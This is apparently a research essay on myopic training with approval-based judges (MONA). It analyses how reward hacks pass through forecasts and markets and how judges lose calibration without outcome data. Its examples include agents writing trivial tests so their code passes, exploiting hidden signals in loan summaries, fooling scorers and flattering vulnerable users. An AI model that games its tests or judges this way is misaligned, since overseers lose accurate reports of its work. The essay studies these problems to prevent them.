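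How much the overseer learns from the next state depends on the size of a step. If a step is a single click, the next state is a page. If it is an hour of research, the next state may be a finished experiment with its results. If the test-writing agent wrote its tests and its program in one step, the next state could include the pass rate, and the overseer would be judging in hindsight.

Even a small step can reveal a score. Suppose an agent edits the script that times a slow database report and runs it in the same step. The overseer then sees a faster time and may well approve the step. The developer should remove test results, timings and similar numbers from the next state unless the agent cannot affect how they are measured.

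Another commenter suggested letting the overseer undo an action after seeing its result. This would stop one bad click from spoiling the rest of the episode, but it wouldn't work for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

### Lengthening the agent's horizon

A developer can also leave the judge outcome-free and let the agent learn from a few steps of real reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this $M$-step myopia. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

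$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^I_i + \gamma\, r^I_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^M r^I_{i+M}\big] + r^A_{i+M+1}$$

where each subscript gives the step that a reward belongs to, and the expectation averages over the ways the environment may respond to the agent. The immediate rewards inside the window count directly, and approval for the step after the window stands in for everything later. (The sum has $M+1$ terms, while the experiments count plain MONA as a horizon of one, so the exact value of $M$ depends on who is counting.) A smaller discount also makes an agent more short-sighted, but its effect fades gradually. Here, nearby rewards count almost fully and later ones don't count directly at all.

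Letting in some outcome information makes the agent depend less on the judge. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval to simulate poorer foresight. The noise hurt performance, and the noisier the approval was, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera, but they could recognise it only because they already knew what the hack looked like.

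A short horizon doesn't reliably rule out long hacks. If a setup action also happens to earn a high reward within the window, the agent can learn it by accident, and it then needs fewer than $M$ steps to exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack. Rewards beyond the horizon can also influence the agent indirectly. With a two-step horizon, for example, the credit for step one includes the reward from step two, and training has taught the agent to use step two to prepare for step three. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly benign but hard to predict.

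A longer horizon doesn't guarantee more reward. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which only the first choice matters. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91, the highest possible total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one. The first agent would compare 1 with −1 and choose the upper path. The second would compare −9 with 9 and choose the lower path, because it doesn't take the third reward into account. Only an agent that looks all the way to the end is certain to do at least as well as one with a shorter horizon.

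Heath's objective instead adds up the approval for every step inside the window. With a window of four, an action earns credit for its own approval and that of the next three actions, so an agent could gain by steering toward situations where the judge scores generously. His runs with longer windows therefore don't test the formula above.

Lindner described the horizon to Filan as a way to trade off safety and performance. He advised choosing the largest step size at which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Developers would have to find that size partly by thinking through specific threats and partly by testing how well their oversight works over different lengths of time. The same advice applies to the horizon, since ten short steps with a window of ten give the agent about as much room to act as one long step.

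### Training the judge on outcomes a little

The most permissive design gives outcomes some influence over the judge itself. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed a version in which a strong but untrusted model suggests ideas and a weaker, more trusted one decides what to do with them. Training rewards the strong model only for suggestions the weaker one approves. The weaker model gradually learns from results which ideas work, but it gets much less of this training than an ordinary agent would.

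Shah replied that if developers train the weaker model on the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and will no longer restrict it. He thought this was close to fatal for the proposal. Without that training, he expected developers to lose some of the benefits of reinforcement learning, although he was less sure of that.

The commenter disagreed, arguing that a weaker model that accepted everything would give every suggestion the highest score. The strong model would then learn to write impressive nonsense, and the weaker model would have to become selective again. On this view, outcomes affect the strong model only through the weaker model's predictions and values, and the strong model gets no credit for plans the weaker model can't follow.

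Caleb Biddulph wrote that if developers never update the weaker model, the strong one learns to answer its questions in advance and anticipate its preferences, which is essentially MONA. If they do update it, he expected the strong model to end up suggesting whatever maximises reward and the weaker one to carry it out. With only a little training, the weaker model would be motivated partly by reward and partly by its original values, with no guarantee of what it would do. He would feel only slightly safer with a little training than with a lot. He hoped MONA would work without this training, but was willing to try it if not.

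The commenter eventually described the idea as a backup. It would be unnecessary where good ideas are easy to recognise, and useless where they are harder to recognise than to come up with. It might help in cases between these, where MONA's agent could learn to flatter a judge that knows too little.

Some arithmetic shows how much "a little" might be. Suppose light training moves each score a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the overseer's forecast to the measured reward. In the programming example, the overseer prefers thorough tests by 0.30, and the measured reward prefers trivial ones by 0.25. The trivial tests come out ahead when

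$$0.25\lambda > 0.30(1-\lambda)$$

which means a $\lambda$ above about 0.55. If the overseer had preferred thorough tests by only 0.02, a $\lambda$ of 0.08 would be enough. Light training is therefore safest where the overseer already has a strong opinion, and those are the cases where the judge needs outcomes least. Small amounts also add up. If each round of training moves the scores 10% of the remaining distance, the trivial tests take the lead in the eighth round, even with the overseer's original preference of 0.30.

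Biddulph mentioned an older idea of his, in which the strong model takes one step of reasoning, the weaker model finishes the task, and the result determines the reward. This ties the strong model's training to real results, but he noted that the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a hack, as the agent in the loan task did with a frozen copy.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary how much outcome information a judge gets and then measure reward hacking, though a few come close.

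Heath fitted his judges to either 512 or 2,048 labelled actions. His labels included outcome information, so the larger set contained more of it. But he reports detailed results only for the best run, which used 512 actions and a sigmoid, so readers can't compare the two sizes. None of his short runs with a trained judge led to much hacking.

*MemReward* (2026) varied the share of training examples with a true reward and used a model to predict rewards for the rest. When the share rose from 20% to 70%, the gap between the resulting agent and one trained entirely on true rewards shrank from 2.10 points to 0.48. The gain from extra labels got smaller as the share increased. Randomly flipping half of the predicted rewards lowered the agent's score by only 1.01 points on average. If the rewards are binary, flipping half makes them random, so the predictions added only about a point over random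 rewards. These figures are test scores from experiments that assumed the true rewards were correct, so they can't show whether a faulty reward would have taught the predictor a hack.

Other recent work trains step-by-step judges either entirely on outcomes or without any. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model marks each step as valid or invalid and then predicts whether the whole attempt is correct. Training rewards only the final prediction, and developers use the step marks as they are. The marks should improve if the model has to check the steps to predict the result. But if a hack also counts as a correct result, the model could learn to mark the steps that set it up as valid. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a step-by-step judge on the probabilities a language model assigns, with no true outcomes. Comparing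 the two approaches, and mixtures of them, on a task with a known hack would help fill the gap.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends mostly on what is wrong with the judge and whether the designer can get audited outcomes. If the judge makes silly mistakes about what an action did, the easiest fix is to show it the next state. This requires small steps and hidden scores, but no audit. If the judge ranks actions well but its approval has the wrong weight against the immediate reward, rescaling approval with a single increasing curve should be enough. The designer should then list the pairs of actions whose order changed and ask the overseer about some of them.

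A bad ranking is harder to fix. If the candidate judges disagree, testing them against audited outcomes may find a better one. If they all make the same mistake, it probably came from the overseer, and only one of the early designs, studying past cases, can correct it.

Lengthening the horizon makes more sense when the judge is noisy but unbiased and the immediate reward is hard to fake over a few steps. The designer should lengthen the horizon one step at a time and stop if the agent's measured reward keeps rising but its audited results don't. Light training of the judge should come last, since nobody knows how much is safe and the effects build up from round to round.

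The designer should also count how often they use the audited outcomes. Choosing among eight judges once passes 3 bits, but doing so every week for a year could pass 156 bits. A designer with no audited outcomes should stick to the next state, because the other designs would have to rely on the measured reward, which the agent may have already learned to fake.

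## Whether forecasts can carry reward hacks without outcome data

An overseer can pass a reward hack on to the judge without seeing an outcome. This happens when they correctly predict that an action will lead to a high score but don't notice that the score will come from a cheat. The judge learns to reproduce their high forecast, and the agent gets credit for the setup action, much as it would from a judge fitted to the rewards.

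### Ngo's argument against myopic training

Richard Ngo made this objection in 2020 in *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, the essay behind one of the caveats in the MONA work. He mainly argues that anyone who can train a capable agent on predictions must be good at predicting consequences, so their approval rewards the agent for consequences anyway.

He supports this with an equivalence. Take any approval function $M(s,a)$ and define an ordinary reward as

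$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the action. An agent with full foresight values an action at its own reward plus the best it can get afterwards. The subtracted term cancels whatever comes afterwards and leaves exactly $M(s,a)$, so this agent prefers the same actions as a myopic agent trained on $M$.

In the triangle problem, the overseer's forecasts were 0.35 for trivial tests and 0.65 for thorough ones. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the best program the agent can then write scores 0.95 after trivial tests and 0.70 after thorough ones. The equivalent reward for step one is 0.35 − 0.95 = −0.60 for trivial tests and 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05 for thorough ones. Adding the program's score gives an ordinary agent a total of 0.35 for trivial tests and 0.65 for thorough ones, so it chooses thorough tests, as the myopic agent does.

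Myopic training is therefore only as safe as the approval it uses. But writing down the equivalent reward requires having the overseer's forecasts first, since that reward subtracts in advance whatever the agent would gain from easy tests. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, accepted the equivalence and asked why anyone would want to use it. The overseer has already worked out which steps deserve credit, and the conversion would make the agent work it out again.

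Ngo also argues that the overseer can be influenced by the future they imagine. For example, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, including the propaganda, and is slightly swayed by it. They give the opening a slightly higher score, which reinforces the planning behind it. If they had thought about the book as a whole, they might have rejected it.

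Few people could imagine a whole book in that much detail. Ngo answers that an overseer whose predictions are too vague to contain the propaganda can't supervise difficult work either. To reward an agent for making the right nuts and bolts months before a rocket is assembled, the overseer has to know which ones the rocket will need. He thinks engineering plans depend on small details more than persuasion does.

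This probably overstates how much detail useful approval requires. A manager can see that a design review is worth doing without knowing which bolts it will change. But vague forecasts don't make the overseer safe either, because a forecast that leaves out the details can also leave out the cheating.

Shah mainly defended approval by arguing that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour score well, while small errors in approval rarely do. If an agent that collects berries tries to take over the world to get more of them, the overseer disapproves of that step. Ngo replied that an overseer who noticed this could also penalise it through an ordinary reward. Another commenter thought that many separate judgements would have to be wrong at once for approval to reward a dangerous plan. Ngo disagreed that they were separate, because each depends on the same prediction of where the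 plan leads, though neither side had experimental evidence. This is a particular worry for a trained foresight model, since a single network scores every step and can make the same mistake each time.

### Foreseeing the payoff but not the cheat

When Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner in 2025, Lindner agreed that a policy of long-term cheating could be optimal even under myopic training, but he doubted that training would find it. In his view, the argument assumes an agent that already plans far ahead and is trying to outwit its overseer. Training moves a model in small steps from wherever it is, so he thought the local incentives mattered more than the best possible policy.

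Filan then made up a case, which he called very unrealistic, in which small steps are enough. An AI makes chemicals and stumbles on one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer predicts that they will feel woozy and give it a thumbs up, takes this as a good sign, and gives a thumbs up now. A slightly more toxic chemical then earns slightly more approval. Lindner did not object to the logic but questioned how likely the case was. He described it as the outcome reward leaking into the approval.

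Filan used this to work out that MONA fails when an overseer knows enough to predict that a setup action will lead to reward, but too little to object to how it does so. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to favour the action, and one who sees that the reward will come through a cheat will disapprove of it. The table applies this to the trivial tests, using invented scores, and adds a column for a forecaster whose only task is to predict the measured reward. Thorough tests get 0.65 throughout.

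| What the forecaster foresees about trivial tests | Asked to predict the reward | Asked whether the designers would want this |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The program will pass them | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The program will pass them and be wrong | 0.95 | 0 |

If the question is badly chosen, even a fully informed forecaster can give forecasts that carry reward hacks. Asking what the designers want helps only when the forecaster can detect the hack.

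Lindner's intuition was that ignorance and full understanding are both more likely than partial understanding, where someone is very good at predicting that a plan will work but doesn't realise that the path to the result is bad. He couldn't think of a good story for how this would happen.

Filan suggested what he called an opaque optimizer, where the AI has something else pursue the goal, such as a computer program, a company or another person. The overseer checks the goal, finds it correct, and rightly expects the optimizer to reach it. But they can't foresee the methods, because the optimizer hasn't chosen them yet. If the AI sets up a company to raise profits, the overseer may correctly predict high profits without foreseeing that they will come from fraud.

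Lindner called this an interesting example and said the overseer has in effect approved in advance anything that raises the chosen measure. He had no general method for designing approval that avoids this problem. Filan suggested forbidding approval for creating optimizers, but he thought optimizers would be hard to recognise, since even talking with friends sort of creates one.

This is the most realistic example, because delegation is an ordinary part of complex work. If an overseer of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had been asked to approve an early step such as "ask the other agents for help", they might well have predicted a better score, but they could not have predicted that the group would get it by fooling the scorer.

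### Why better predictors can make it worse

An overseer who forecasts poorly can use a better predictor's forecasts instead, as Farquhar and colleagues allow. But the agent's plans then only have to make sense to the predictor, which may not pass all of its information on to the overseer.

Their example is a prediction market in the loan task. Traders may notice that a summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality and predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designers wouldn't want it used. An agent that ignores nationality averages at most 0.4, while one that uses it perfectly averages 1. If the market trades a contract that pays whatever the loan decision earns, a trader who spots the hidden signal and expects the decision to follow it can pay 0.4 for something worth about 1. Buying raises the price, and with it the agent's approval. The trader gains nothing by explaining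 the signal, and could lose money if the overseer then cancelled the decision.

Lindner agreed that a market could fail like this if some traders see the hack, although it might still work if none do. Prices depend on how much money traders bet, so one well-funded trader who sees the hack may be enough to cause the failure. A market also pays traders according to real outcomes, so those who spot hacks get richer. Past outcomes gradually determine whose forecasts affect prices most, even though each price is set before the outcome it predicts.

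A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues objected that a market could favour a strategy that no single person understands. Shah agreed that, with a market, it's no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the plan.

The same thing can happen without a market when a judge learns from a group of raters. Let $p$ be the share of raters who foresee that trivial tests will pay, and $d$ the share of those who also see the cheat. If they all answer the question about the designers' wishes, a judge that learns their average gives trivial tests

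$$0.35(1-p) + 0.95\,p(1-d)$$

If $d$ is 20% and 40% of raters foresee the payoff, the judge gives trivial tests about 0.51 and thorough tests 0.65. If better training doubles $p$ to 80% but leaves $d$ unchanged, trivial tests score higher than thorough ones, at about 0.68. If every rater foresees the payoff, about 32% of them must recognise the cheat for thorough tests to keep the higher score. Making raters better at predicting is therefore only safe if they also get better at recognising cheats.

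### Judges that have read about reward hacks

Many foresight models will be language models, which learn from huge amounts of pretraining text as well as from the forecasts a developer gives them. That text includes papers and forum posts that describe reward hacks and how much reward they earn. The MONA paper is public, so a newer judge's pretraining text may include its description of the trivial-test hack. Withholding the outcomes of the actions a judge scores doesn't remove what it has already learned about similar actions.

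Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, showed how much a model's behavior can depend on what it has read about a grader. They trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents written in the style of pretraining text. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at the expense of honesty, and the other described the opposite. Both copies then got a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time.

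These models were acting as agents, so the experiment doesn't show how they would score someone else's actions, but it does show that a model can learn from text alone what a grader rewards, and that this can change its behaviour. The difference between the two versions also matters when choosing a base model for a judge, since many of the strongest models were trained with extensive reinforcement learning on imperfect rewards. That training could have taught a judge to seek a high score, even if its developers never showed it an outcome from the current task.

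Models can also find hacks without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits an older set of gridworld safety tests, found that frontier models without such training got high observed reward but did worse on hidden safety objectives. Some of their behaviour looked safe because they misunderstood the task. A judge could be safe for the same reason, and a better model would lose that protection.

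Language models often recognise cheating when developers ask about it directly. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, most of the model judges made few errors on clearly specified problems, although the set contained only 12 hacks. GPT-5's one false alarm was a legitimate solution with an adjustable parameter, which it mistook for a shortcut.

Results on harder cases are less encouraging. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 to judge whether an agent took them. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases chosen for their difficulty, each judge matched the human label on 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, but the human label contradicted both of them in 5 of the 23. If the human labels were right, a second judge wouldn't have caught those errors. The sample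 is small and unrepresentative, so it doesn't give a general error rate.

All these judges looked at finished work, where a cheat is easier to see than in the setup action alone. They were also asked about cheating, whereas a developer who wants a forecast might ask for a predicted score.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained chatbots on that kind of forecast. A language model read each conversation and predicted how satisfied the user would be, with no information about what happened to the user afterward. In half the conversations, the simulated user had short-sighted preferences, such as wanting an excuse to drink. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and a different language model rated how harmful their answers were.

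Many of the chatbots learned to give harmful encouragement to the users who wanted it. In one exchange, a 23-year-old asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot says they would be a fool not to try. The forecast of the user's satisfaction was probably accurate. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in a life-coaching task but more in the other two tasks, general advice and political questions. A chatbot could also raise its score without harm, by giving a warmer or more personal answer.

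This is evidence that training on an accurate forecast of a flawed score can teach bad behaviour even if the forecaster never sees the consequences. It doesn't isolate the effect of which question is asked, because different models predicted satisfaction and rated harm. Each conversation was a single turn, so these were single-step hacks. In a cleaner test, the same judge would see the same setup actions and both predict the score and say whether the designers would approve.

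### Replies and how well they are tested

Lindner's reply about local incentives has the most experimental support, though less than it seems. The MONA agents didn't learn to set up hacks in either language-model task, but neither judge was trying to predict the payoff. Those judges belong in the top row of the table, where everyone agrees that MONA should work. The hack came back in the grounded approval experiment, where the approval did track results.

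Another reply is to ask about endorsement instead of reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) contains a judge prompt along these lines, with separate questions about whether an answer exploits the stated metric in a way the requester "would clearly not want" and how good the answer really is. The prompt includes an example of a hacked answer and an honest one, which a developer can only provide for a hack they already know about. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* used judge prompts that described how the evaluator worked and listed general ways of manipulating evaluations, without revealing the particular hack.

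Both prompts are for detecting hacks, so they don't test endorsement wording on forecasts. The wording should help most when the judge is a language model that already knows about a hack, because it gives the judge a reason to use that knowledge against the agent. It won't help with an opaque optimizer, because neither the judge nor anyone else knows yet how the optimizer will get its result.

The overseer can also require forecasters to explain how an action helps. Filan thought that carefully imagining how an action leads to its result might avoid the problem. The overseer could ignore forecasts without such an explanation and reject explanations that describe a cheat. A trader who wrote "the tone reveals nationality, so the decision will match the label" would expose the hack, and "the company will find a way to raise profits" wouldn't count as an explanation. But the overseer would also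 ignore correct forecasts based on hunches.

This rule depends on honest reasons. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without saying so, so a judge's written reason may not be what determined its score. Reasons from the agent are even riskier, since *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that judges became less accurate when hacks came with explanations. The reasons should therefore come from the forecaster, who is not rewarded for the agent's success, and the overseer should check some of them against what the forecaster knew. Neither paper tests forecasts with such reasons attached.

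### Plotting hacks against the forecaster's strength

Filan and Lindner disagree about how common the dangerous middle ground is. To measure this, researchers could train the same agent against forecasters of increasing strength on a single task with a known hack, then plot the agent's hacking rate against forecaster strength.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* comes close to providing such a curve. More accurate monitors left less reward hacking, and realistic monitors did worse than idealised ones. But its monitors only had to recognise cheating, so greater accuracy only worked against hacking. A stronger forecaster also gets better at predicting payoffs, so reward hacking might rise with forecaster strength before it falls.

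The test-writing task would suit this, with judges from one model family in perhaps six sizes, none of which would see outcomes. The researchers would first measure each judge's strength on held-out finished episodes, by checking how well it predicts from the tests alone whether the program will pass them and whether it will be correct. They would then train agents myopically on the scores from three versions of each judge. The first version would predict the pass rate, the second would estimate how far the designers would endorse the tests, and the third would give that estimate with a reason that a separate checker must accept. A hack would be an episode where the program passes the agent's tests but fails most of the hidden ones.

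If Filan's middle ground is common, the endorsement curve should be a hump, with few hacks under the weakest and strongest judges and many in between. If Lindner's intuition is right, the curve should stay near zero. When judges are asked the pass-rate question, hacking should rise with judge strength and stay high. Any rise may be sudden, because an agent's preference changes as soon as its judge ranks trivial tests above thorough ones. Six judge sizes might miss a narrow hump, so the researchers should add more sizes wherever the ranking changes.

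They would also need a hack that can't be in the judges' training data. They could invent one and use Højmark and colleagues' method to control what information each judge gets about it. One copy of the judge would get no documents about the hack, a second would get documents saying that the setup action leads to high scores, and a third would get the same documents plus an explanation of why the results are worthless. The second copy would be the kind of forecaster Lindner found hard to imagine. If an agent trained on its endorsements still didn't hack, his point about local incentives would have held up in a much harder test than any in the MONA paper.

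## What the judge loses in calibration

Even without cheating, a judge trained without outcomes can be wrong about how much an action helps, and nothing in its training will correct it. If it gives a hundred actions a score of 0.7 and only fifty lead to a working program, it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often actions succeed. Training on audited outcomes would pull those scores down towards 0.5. The loss from training without outcomes depends on whether the overseer's mistakes are random or systematic, and on whether they change which action gets the higher score.

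### Being right on average and ranking correctly

Suppose half of the test suites an agent writes are good and half are poor. The agent writes a working program 80% of the time after good tests and 40% of the time after poor tests, so 60% of its programs work. Four hypothetical judges estimate the chance of a working program from the tests alone.

| Judge | Good tests | Poor tests | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
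|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Reversed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) explains the usual way of splitting it, which dates from 1973:

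$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

Here $n_k$ cases out of $N$ received the forecast $f_k$, a share $o_k$ of them succeeded, and $\bar o$ is the overall success rate. The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different success rates. The third, uncertainty, is the same for every judge and equals 0.24 here.

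The constant judge is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than the pessimistic judge, but it gives an agent no reason to write good tests. The pessimistic judge scores every test 0.3 too low but still ranks them correctly. Resolution doesn't measure ranking either, because the reversed judge separates the two groups as well as the perfect judge but gives the wrong group higher scores. Ranking needs its own measure, usually the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

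An average score can also hide a failure to predict rare events. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), half the questions are coin flips and half concern events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips scores about 0.1, and so looks better. If setup actions are rare, a judge could misjudge all of them and still have a good average.

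### How many outcomes it takes to beat a biased forecast

Because a foresight model learns the average forecast, it keeps only the overseer's systematic errors. If a single forecast has a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A foresight model fitted to enough such forecasts can reduce this to the 0.01 that comes from bias, but no further.

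The alternative is to estimate the success rate from audited outcomes. If an action of some kind succeeds with probability $p$, a single yes-or-no outcome misses $p$ by $1-p$ when the action succeeds and by $p$ when it fails, so its expected squared error is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging $n$ independent outcomes divides this by $n$. A forecast with bias $b$ has squared error $b^2$ however many forecasts the judge learns from, so outcomes win once

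$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

With $p = 0.6$, the numerator is 0.24.

| Bias of the forecasts | Outcomes needed to match them |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 96 |
| 0.02 | 600 |

These counts are for each kind of case. A developer whose agent meets a hundred kinds would need 2,400 audited outcomes to match an overseer with a bias of 0.1, and 60,000 to match one with a bias of 0.02. The loss from withholding outcomes is therefore small when the overseer is good and audits are expensive, and it grows as the overseer gets worse and audits get cheaper.

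At the break-even point, the standard error of the outcomes equals the bias, so the developer couldn't tell from them that the overseer was biased. Detecting the bias at two standard errors takes four times as many outcomes, which is 96 for a bias of 0.1. Combining the sources also helps most at the break-even point, where an equal mix of forecast and outcomes has half the squared error of either one.

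All this assumes that the outcomes are honest. Suppose the measured success rate is $q = p + c$, where $c$ is the amount by which hacking or a faulty measure inflates it. The outcomes now have a bias of their own, and they beat the forecasts only if

$$n > \frac{q(1-q)}{b^2-c^2}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, an inflation of $c = 0.05$ raises the number of outcomes needed from 24 to 31, and $c = 0.09$ raises it to 113. Once $c$ is as large as $b$, no number of outcomes is enough. If programs written after trivial tests pass 95% of the time but work only 30% of the time, $c$ is 0.65, and an overseer who guesses 0.35 will be closer to the truth on average, however many outcomes are collected.

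The calculation also leaves out three things. Real situations don't come in separate kinds, and a neural network applies what it learns about one situation to similar ones, so it may need fewer outcomes per kind than the formula suggests. A judge trained on few forecasts still reproduces some of the noise in the overseer's predictions. Outcomes also depend on the agent that produced them, so old ones become less useful as the agent changes.

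### Experts and models of experts

Psychologists compared human judges with models of those judges long before language models existed. In judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to statistical bootstrapping), researchers ask an expert to predict the result in many cases, fit a simple equation to the predictions, and use the equation in place of the expert. They fit the equation without using any actual results, so it is a very small outcome-free foresight model.

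Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed 29 clinical psychologists' judgements of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists used each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality test to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the equations' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

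| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 |
| Model of the average rating | 0.33 |
| Formula based on known diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Best linear fit to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

For 86% of the psychologists, the model fitted to their judgments was more accurate than they were. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the figure was still 72%. But the average gain in correlation was only 0.03, and the typical model was 0.15 below the best linear fit. Goldberg fitted and tested the best fit on the same 861 patients, which gives it a slight advantage, but with only 11 weights this can't explain much of the gap.

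The lens model, a standard equation in this research, shows where the rest of the loss comes from. The correlation between a linear model of an expert and the truth is

$$r_m = G \times R_e$$

where $R_e$ is the correlation that the best linear fit achieves and $G$ measures how closely the expert's way of weighing the evidence agrees with the best way. For the typical psychologist, 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Fitting a model removes the day-to-day inconsistency, which doesn't appear in this formula, but leaves $G$ as it was. Averaging all 29 psychologists raised $G$ only to 0.72, so most of the misjudgement was common to them.

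Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviewed eleven comparisons of this kind. The model was more accurate than the expert in eight, less accurate in one and about equal in two. In one of these studies, published in 1971, Robyn Dawes fitted an equation to a committee's decisions on 384 applicants to a psychology PhD programme. The equation predicted students' later success about twice as well as the committee had, but he could check only 19 students, all of whom the committee had admitted.

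The review also contains some clear cases of inherited error. In one, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions rose with a patient's suspiciousness (a correlation of 0.49), which was almost unrelated to actual assaults (−0.03). In another, interviewers of Israeli conscripts gave higher ratings to independent-minded men. Success was measured by staying out of disciplinary trouble, and there was little reason to expect independence to help with that. The model of the interviewers applied their preference for independence more consistently than they did and predicted slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.216 compared with their 0.230.

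A study of advertising sales forecasts at *Time* magazine is one of the few to compare managers' forecasts with both a model of the managers and a model fitted to actual sales. The model of the managers had errors 6.4% smaller than the managers' own, and the model fitted to sales did better than both. Armstrong therefore recommends bootstrapping mainly where outcome data are missing or poor. MONA's proponents would also recommend it where such data exist but an agent has had a chance to corrupt them.

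Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that the method improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". The largest body of evidence is Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), a meta-analysis of 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, has 249 tasks.) On average, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, models of the judges would reach 0.64, and the best linear fits to the outcomes reached 0.79. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 figure from the lens model and warn that only a test on new cases can establish it. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), who corrected a later meta-analysis for measurement error, think earlier work underestimated the gain.

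The gain from modelling was larger when the judges had less expertise and no chance to learn. When judges could learn, being told how the evidence relates to the outcome helped them, but seeing the outcome of each judgement didn't. This is some evidence for showing an overseer both each past result and how it came about.

A modern judge may not bring the same gain. All these models were linear, and Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even linear models with random weights could beat real judges. The benefit may therefore come partly from the simple form of the equation, which a neural network doesn't have. The patients and applicants also weren't learning to get better ratings, as an agent does. And correlation is closer to a measure of ranking than of calibration, so these studies don't show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% probability.

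### Language models that learn from crowds

Recent work on forecasting world events does measure calibration. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing an outcome-free judge in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. They collected 11,355 resolved yes-or-no questions, mostly on politics and economics, from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. A large language model made a first forecast for each question, and a one-billion-parameter model learned to correct it. They trained the smaller model on human forecasts, on the actual results, or on both, and tested it on questions that resolved after the training period.

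The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 4 makes the first forecast. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of similar forecasts.

| What the small model learned from | Brier score | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No small model, first forecast only | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Results only | 0.127 | 0.729 | 0.030 |
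| Human forecasts only | 0.125 | 0.744 | 0.032 |
| Both | 0.126 | 0.744 | 0.036 |
| Both, with 0.1 added to every human forecast | 0.137 | 0.739 | 0.109 |
| Both, with half the human forecasts replaced by random numbers | 0.144 | 0.728 | 0.138 |
| Both, with every human forecast moved halfway to 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.733 | 0.174 |

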